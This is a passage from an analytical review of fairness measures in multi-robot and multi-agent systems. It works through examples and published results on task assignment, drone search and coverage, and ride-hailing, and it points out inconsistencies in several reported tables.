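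The workload is the number of useful steps each agent completes. Moving around and doing nothing don't count, so an agent can't improve the index by wandering. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025), used a fixed penalty that combined the Gini coefficient of the workloads with a measure of how badly agents' skills matched their tasks.

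Ekpo and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation where three hospital workers with different skills resuscitate a patient. The workers must fetch a board, place it under the patient, compress the chest, fetch a breathing mask and give breaths, in that order.

| Training | Task success | Jain's index | Episodes that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0.33 | – |
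| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 87% | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty, weight 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| Threshold 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

Without a fairness term, the index was 0.33, the lowest possible for three agents, meaning one agent did essentially all the work. A threshold of 0.85 raised the index to 0.93, and the team succeeded slightly more often than it did without the term.

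Two of the rows are internally inconsistent. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average couldn't be as low as 0.67, and if every episode reached 0.65, the average couldn't be 0.64. The average index and the rate of meeting the threshold must come from different episodes or calculations. The claim that a designer can set a level and get it is therefore well supported only at 0.55 and 0.85.

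The fixed penalties were also a weak comparison. A constant weight of 30 gave an index of 0.47, while the adaptive method reached 0.93 with a weight capped at 20. A heavier penalty can't explain the adaptive method's better result, so the difference probably comes from how the two penalties measure imbalance or how the weight changes during training. At a threshold of 0.85 the weight stayed at the cap, so the program was still penalising unfairness as heavily as it could when training ended.

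### Fair in training, unfair in a particular run

All of these methods improve fairness over the episodes that a team meets in training. In *FairTest*, Wang and Xie (2026) note that a trained team can still behave unfairly in situations it did not meet in training. Their program searches for such episodes, running up to 18,000 per search. It starts from random runs of the trained team, keeps those that seem most likely to be unfair, and combines and alters them to make new ones. An episode counts as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards is at or below a chosen threshold.

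To avoid running every candidate to the end, the program predicts which are likely to be unfair. It also favours episodes where a policy rates actions almost equally, since a small change there can alter the outcome. On three standard simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, this found on average 221% more unfair episodes than the best of four other search methods.

In a typical failure, three pursuers chase one target, and each pursuer's reward is minus its distance to the target. Two pursuers stay close while the third falls far behind. The index can miss a worse outcome, because it would be 1 if all three fell equally far behind. The tested algorithms maximise the team's reward and have no fairness term. Applying the same search to Fair-MARL or FEN would show whether their average gains persist in the worst episodes, which matter most to an operator when one drone runs out of battery.

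Agents that train separately pose a further problem. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) simulates two companies whose drones learned separately to avoid collisions and then shared the same airspace. It compares the companies by dividing the shorter average mission time by the longer, so times of 8 and 10 minutes would score 80%. When both companies used the same method and configuration, the score was about 99%. When one company had a stronger configuration, its drones finished sooner. None of the training methods above would prevent this, because each needs a single designer who can set the rewards for the whole team.

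Aloor and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, on a two-dimensional map, and list sensor errors, delayed messages and hardware limits as future work. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained robots in simulation to divide the job of tending several machines, then ran the learned policies on physical robots with their arms switched off. The robots served the machines safely, using their own sensors. The team also had to study how often each robot receives a new command, which a simple simulator can ignore. Late commands lengthen some robots' trips more than others', so a team that shares the driving evenly in simulation may not do so on a factory floor.

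## Should fairness be measured among the robots or among those they serve?

In a network, each flow carries data for somebody, so a division that is fair among flows is usually fair among users too. This doesn't always hold for robots and their customers, because a robot's trip and a customer's wait are different quantities, and evening out one can make the other worse.

Suppose two identical robots each take five minutes to drive a kilometre. Robot A has driven 10 km today and is 1 km from a new customer. Robot B has driven 2 km and is 8 km away.

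| Robot sent | A's total (km) | B's total (km) | Customer's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| B | 10 | 10 | 40 minutes |

Leximin and every variance-based score select B when applied to the robots' daily distances. Under B, the customer waits 35 minutes longer and the team drives 7 km more, just to equalize the distances the two robots drive. An owner who wants even wear could instead swap the robots' areas overnight, without making any customer wait longer.

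The distances robots drive may also give no information about how long customers wait. If a robot drives a 12 km loop with customers 1, 2 and 3 km along it, they wait 5, 10 and 15 minutes. If it drives the loop backwards, it still covers 12 km, but they wait 55, 50 and 45 minutes.

### Spare robots and the longest wait

*Fair Robust Assignment using Redundancy* (Malencia, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) measures fairness only among those served. Its example is a team of robots that brings emergency supplies to people in different places when travel times are uncertain. Every person already has one robot on the way, and a few robots are spare. Sending a spare robot to someone can shorten their expected wait, because whichever robot arrives first makes the delivery.

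Suppose person 1's robot will take either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal chances, and person 2's will take either 24 or 28. The expected waits are 20 and 26 minutes. A second robot with the same odds would cut person 1's expected wait by five minutes, to 15, or person 2's by one minute, to 25. Malencia and colleagues would send it to person 2, who has the longer expected wait.

They justify this with Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them. On this argument, someone who might turn out to be either person should choose the plan that is best for whoever waits longest. This follows only if the chooser is strongly averse to bad outcomes. Someone who was equally likely to be either person and wanted only the shortest expected wait would choose the other plan, where it is 20.5 minutes instead of 22.5.

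Finding the best use of several spare robots is NP-hard. Choosing them one at a time by how much each shortens the longest wait can give very poor results. If two people tie for the longest wait, for example, no single robot shortens it, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. Malencia and colleagues therefore set a target wait and add the robots that do most to bring everyone within it, ignoring any gain beyond the target. If this takes too many robots, they raise the target, and otherwise they lower it, halving the range of possible targets each time.

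The method's longest wait is provably no worse than the best possible for a given number of robots, but only if the method may use more robots than that, about four times as many in the tests. Without extra robots there is no guarantee, but on 1,000 small random problems the method usually found the best plan and was never more than 10% worse.

The fair method was also compared with one that minimises the average wait, on 500 random road networks with 20 robots sent to 16 tasks. The averaging method spread the four spare robots almost evenly over the tasks, and in more than half of the networks it did not shorten the longest wait. The fair method shortened the longest wait much more, but the average wait less.

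Neither method accounts for how much the robots drive. A spare robot that arrives second has made an unnecessary trip, so this plan would look wasteful by any measure of the team's driving. The extra driving may be acceptable for medicine deliveries, but much less so for lunch deliveries.

### Individuals, groups and places

A planner that compares people instead of robots must also choose whether to compare individuals or groups. Malencia (2023), in *Fairness in Multi Robot Systems*, calls this choice "perspective" and moves from comparing individuals to comparing whole populations served by a few robots. Suppose two people in the north of a city wait 10 minutes each, while two in the south wait 1 and 19. Both districts average 10 minutes, so comparing the groups shows no unfairness, although one person waits nearly twice the average.

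*Constrained Learning for Decentralized Multi-Objective Coverage Control* (2024) describes a method by Malencia and others for robots that spread out over an area to serve several population groups. The method aims to minimize the cost of the worst-served group. A strict maximum depends on only one group at a time, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For group costs of 5 and 6, this gives log(e⁵ + e⁶) ≈ 6.3, which is close to the true maximum of 6 but also changes slightly when the better-served group's cost changes.

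When the people served belong to different groups, fairness can also mean the absence of social bias. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drone that searches Oxford for survivors after a disaster. It has a limited range, starts from a base in the city centre, and uses census data to head for densely populated areas. The centre is full of students in their twenties, so a thorough search around the base finds many people, most of them young and healthy. Older people, who live farther out, might survive for less time without help. The drone's route favours the young because of where people live, even though nobody programmed it to prefer them.

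Brandão and colleagues distinguish fairness to places, such as how often a robot visits each hospital room, from fairness to the groups of people it meets. They express several principles for each as formulas, some of which are network criteria under other names. Their prioritarian rule, which gives more weight to those who have less, adds up the square roots of the number of visits to each place. Apart from a constant factor, this is alpha-fairness with α = ½. Their Rawlsian rule for places maximises the number of visits to the least-visited place.

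The Rawlsian rule for groups is described as maximising the chance of being found for the group least likely to be found, but its formula uses each group's share of the people found. Suppose one route finds 300 younger and 100 older people, and another finds 60 of each. The smaller share is 25% on the first route and 50% on the second, so the formula selects the second, although it finds fewer people in both groups. Jain's index rewards waste in the same way. Dividing the number of people found in each group by the group's size would avoid this.

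In a shorter summary of the work (2020), Brandão reports a real case of the same fault. A route planned to find equal numbers of men and women could find fewer of both than one that found them in the same proportions as the city's population.

The summary also reports that the drone found fewer people as the planner came closer to matching the city's mix of ages, because older residents live farther from the centre and are more scattered. No route matched the mix exactly. Leaving survivors unfound for the sake of fairness is much harder to accept than losing a few megabits.

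Such routes are also hard to plan. Standard path-finding methods add up a penalty for each step, but whether the next street improves the mix depends on whom the drone has already found. Brandão and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which doesn't guarantee the best route. Replacing the true measure of fairness with a sum of penalties per step made the results twice as unfair.

### DISPATCH: tasks as the participants

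Liu and colleagues treat the tasks as the participants in DISPATCH, the system whose utility combines discounted distance with skill. Each task j has an importance weight wⱼ. If robot i gives task j a fraction xᵢⱼ of its effort, the task's utility Uⱼ is the sum of uᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all robots, where uᵢⱼ is the robot's skill at the task multiplied by 0.97 for every unit of distance between them. The planner maximises

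w₁ log U₁ + w₂ log U₂ + … + wₙ log Uₙ.

This is the Eisenberg–Gale programme, named after a 1959 paper on betting, and it amounts to weighted proportional fairness. It also describes a market in which the tasks are buyers of robots' time and their weights are their budgets.

DISPATCH has as many robots as tasks and sends one robot to each task. Each Uⱼ is then the utility uᵢⱼ of the robot i that task j gets, so the planner can calculate wⱼ log uᵢⱼ for every robot-task pair in advance. The best plan is the assignment with the largest total, which the Hungarian algorithm finds.

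Liu and colleagues present this as an equivalent form of the original programme, but it is equivalent only if robots can't divide their time. Suppose one robot has a utility of 0.8 on either of two equally important tasks and the other has 0.2 on either. If each robot spends half its time on each task, both tasks get 0.5. If each robot must choose one, the tasks get 0.8 and 0.2, and the sum of the logarithms is the same whichever task gets the better robot. As in the earlier examples with indivisible tasks, neither assignment passes Kelly's test. Liu and colleagues prove only that the one-to-one plan is Pareto efficient.

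The robots must find the tasks as they go, from their own sensors and from messages that neighbours relay. The training resembles Fair-MARL's, but the central program assigns tasks by solving the Eisenberg–Gale programme, and robots also earn rewards for discovering, working on and finishing tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared the learned policy with four planners:

- **Central:** solves the same programme with full information.
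- **Online:** lets the robots explore with unlimited communication and assigns tasks in batches as they turn up.
- **Skill only:** maximises total skill and ignores distance.
- **Distance only:** minimises the longest trip and ignores skill.

The fairness score is Jain's index of each task's utility divided by its weight, so serving a less important task worse can raise the score. The last column gives the time ten robots take to finish all the work, in the simulator's units.

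| Method | 3 robots | 7 robots | 10 robots | 15 robots | Time, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 2.73 |
| Online | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 6.79 |
| Central | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 2.76 |
| Skill only | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 5.51 |
| Distance only | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 5.84 |

The learned policy comes close to the central planner on both measures, which is the paper's most solid result. With the learned policy, robots drove 7% farther than with the central planner in teams of ten and 4% farther in teams of fifteen.

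The comparison with the last two rows is weak evidence about the fairness rule. One of those planners ignores distance, the other ignores skill, and both ignore the weights, while the score depends on all three. The weights also seem to set how much work each task involves, so only the first three methods can send the fastest robots to the biggest jobs. That probably explains most of the difference in finishing time. A better test would compare the rule with a planner that maximises the weighted sum of the same utilities without the logarithm.

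The distance-only planner also looks faulty. Two random points in a square are on average 0.52 side lengths apart, so pairing 15 robots with tasks at random on a map 3.2 units wide would give a total straight-line distance of about 25 units. With the planner that minimises the longest trip, the robots drove 25.4 units, when they should have driven far less.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the fairness rule in another experiment, with seven robots. They removed the fair assignment from the training reward and rewarded the team simply for having some robot near each task. The index fell from 0.755 to 0.737. The work took 32% longer and the robots drove 15% farther, so the assignment clearly helped the robots coordinate. But the team trained without any fairness rule still scored well above the two weaker planners, which scored 0.64 and 0.66. This suggests that the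 logarithm contributes little to the gap in the table.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a warehouse with five different robots, using the central planner. The index was 0.75 for the fair plan, 0.61 for skill only and 0.67 for distance only. The skill-only plan finished soonest, in 51.8 time units against 54.5, and had the shortest total distance. The jobs included a stack of pallets, a gas canister and a cardboard box, all presumably belonging to one warehouse. Neither objects nor robots have a claim to fair treatment, so fairness among tasks matters only when different people are waiting for them. Here the warehouse would have reason to prefer the faster plan.

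The system doesn't try to share the burden among the robots. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work, and mention battery life and energy use as reasons to consider it.

### Scoring both sides

*ORCHID* (Lai and Choy, 2026) measures fairness among the drones and among the users separately. The simulated drones act as flying base stations after a disaster, in a square 2 km wide with 100 users and one surviving ground station. One Jain's index measures how evenly the users are divided among the drones, and another measures how equal the users' data rates are, counting unserved users as zero. The training reward includes both indices, along with coverage and energy efficiency.

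Lai and Choy tested two ways for a drone to divide its bandwidth among its users. As on the Wi-Fi channel, proportional fairness divides the resource equally, while max-min fairness gives users equal data rates, so those with weak signals get more bandwidth. With six drones, max-min fairness raised the median lowest rate among served users from 0.35 to 0.58 Mb/s.

That figure leaves out the worst-off users. The trained drones covered only about 78–80% of users, so roughly one in five had no connection under either rule, and dividing bandwidth differently can't help them because no drone reaches them.

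The drones' loads hardly changed. With six drones, the load index was 0.404 under max-min fairness and 0.396 under proportional fairness. With ten, it was 0.355 and 0.378, respectively. Better protection for the slowest served user didn't always come with a more even load on the drones. There is little reason to expect the two measures to move together here, because each user connects to the drone with the strongest signal, regardless of how that drone divides its bandwidth. The small differences in load must come from training a separate policy for each rule.

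It is also unclear whether a drone with more users bears a heavier burden. In Lai and Choy's model, hovering takes about 394 watts and transmitting takes at most 0.2, so extra users barely affect the battery. An uneven load harms the users of the crowded drone, who have to share its bandwidth. The load index therefore matters in practice because of its effect on users, even though it compares drones.

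### When both sides are people

In ride-hailing, the vehicles have human drivers, so fairness matters for both drivers and riders. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* cites evidence of unfairness to both: riders with darker skin had more trips cancelled, and some drivers struggled to earn a sustainable income. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) defines separate fairness measures for drivers and riders, and its rider measures compare how the service treats different groups.

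Sühr, Biega and colleagues note in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* that platforms have traditionally focused on satisfying passengers. According to *Uber Stable* (2024), they propose that drivers should earn in proportion to the time they are active, with fairness judged over many trips instead of one. This is weighted fairness with active hours as the weights. Their matching algorithms reduce income inequality and try to spread the resulting increase in waiting times fairly among customers.

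The example at the start of this section looks different if A and B are drivers and B has had little work today. Sending B to the distant customer would still make the customer wait an extra 35 minutes, but it would give B some income as well as evening out the mileage. People could reasonably disagree about whether that income justifies the wait, but B now has a claim to weigh against the customer's.

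Robots with one owner have no claim to fair treatment among themselves. The owner may still care about wear and batteries, but these usually call for a limit rather than equality. For instance, a planner can refuse to send out any robot with less than 20% of its charge, and otherwise choose the plan that is fairest to the customers. Above that limit, making the robots' charge more even brings little benefit.

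When robots belong to different owners, any disadvantage to a robot falls on its owner, so fairness should be measured between owners rather than between robots. If one company's two drones have delays of 1 and 9 minutes and another's have delays of 5 and 5, both companies have the same total delay, but a score calculated over the four drones would show an imbalance.

When robots have different owners, a planner has to consider both the owners and the customers. One way is to set a maximum wait and, among the plans that meet it, choose the one that is fairest to the owners. With a limit of 15 minutes in the example, the planner has to send A. If A and B belong to different companies, B's owner can pay A's for the extra kilometre. Owners can settle their differences with money afterwards if they agree on a price, but a customer who needed a delivery within 15 minutes can't get the lost time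 back. Similarly, if A and B are drivers, a platform could top up B's pay instead of sending B 8 km to a customer whom A could reach in five minutes.
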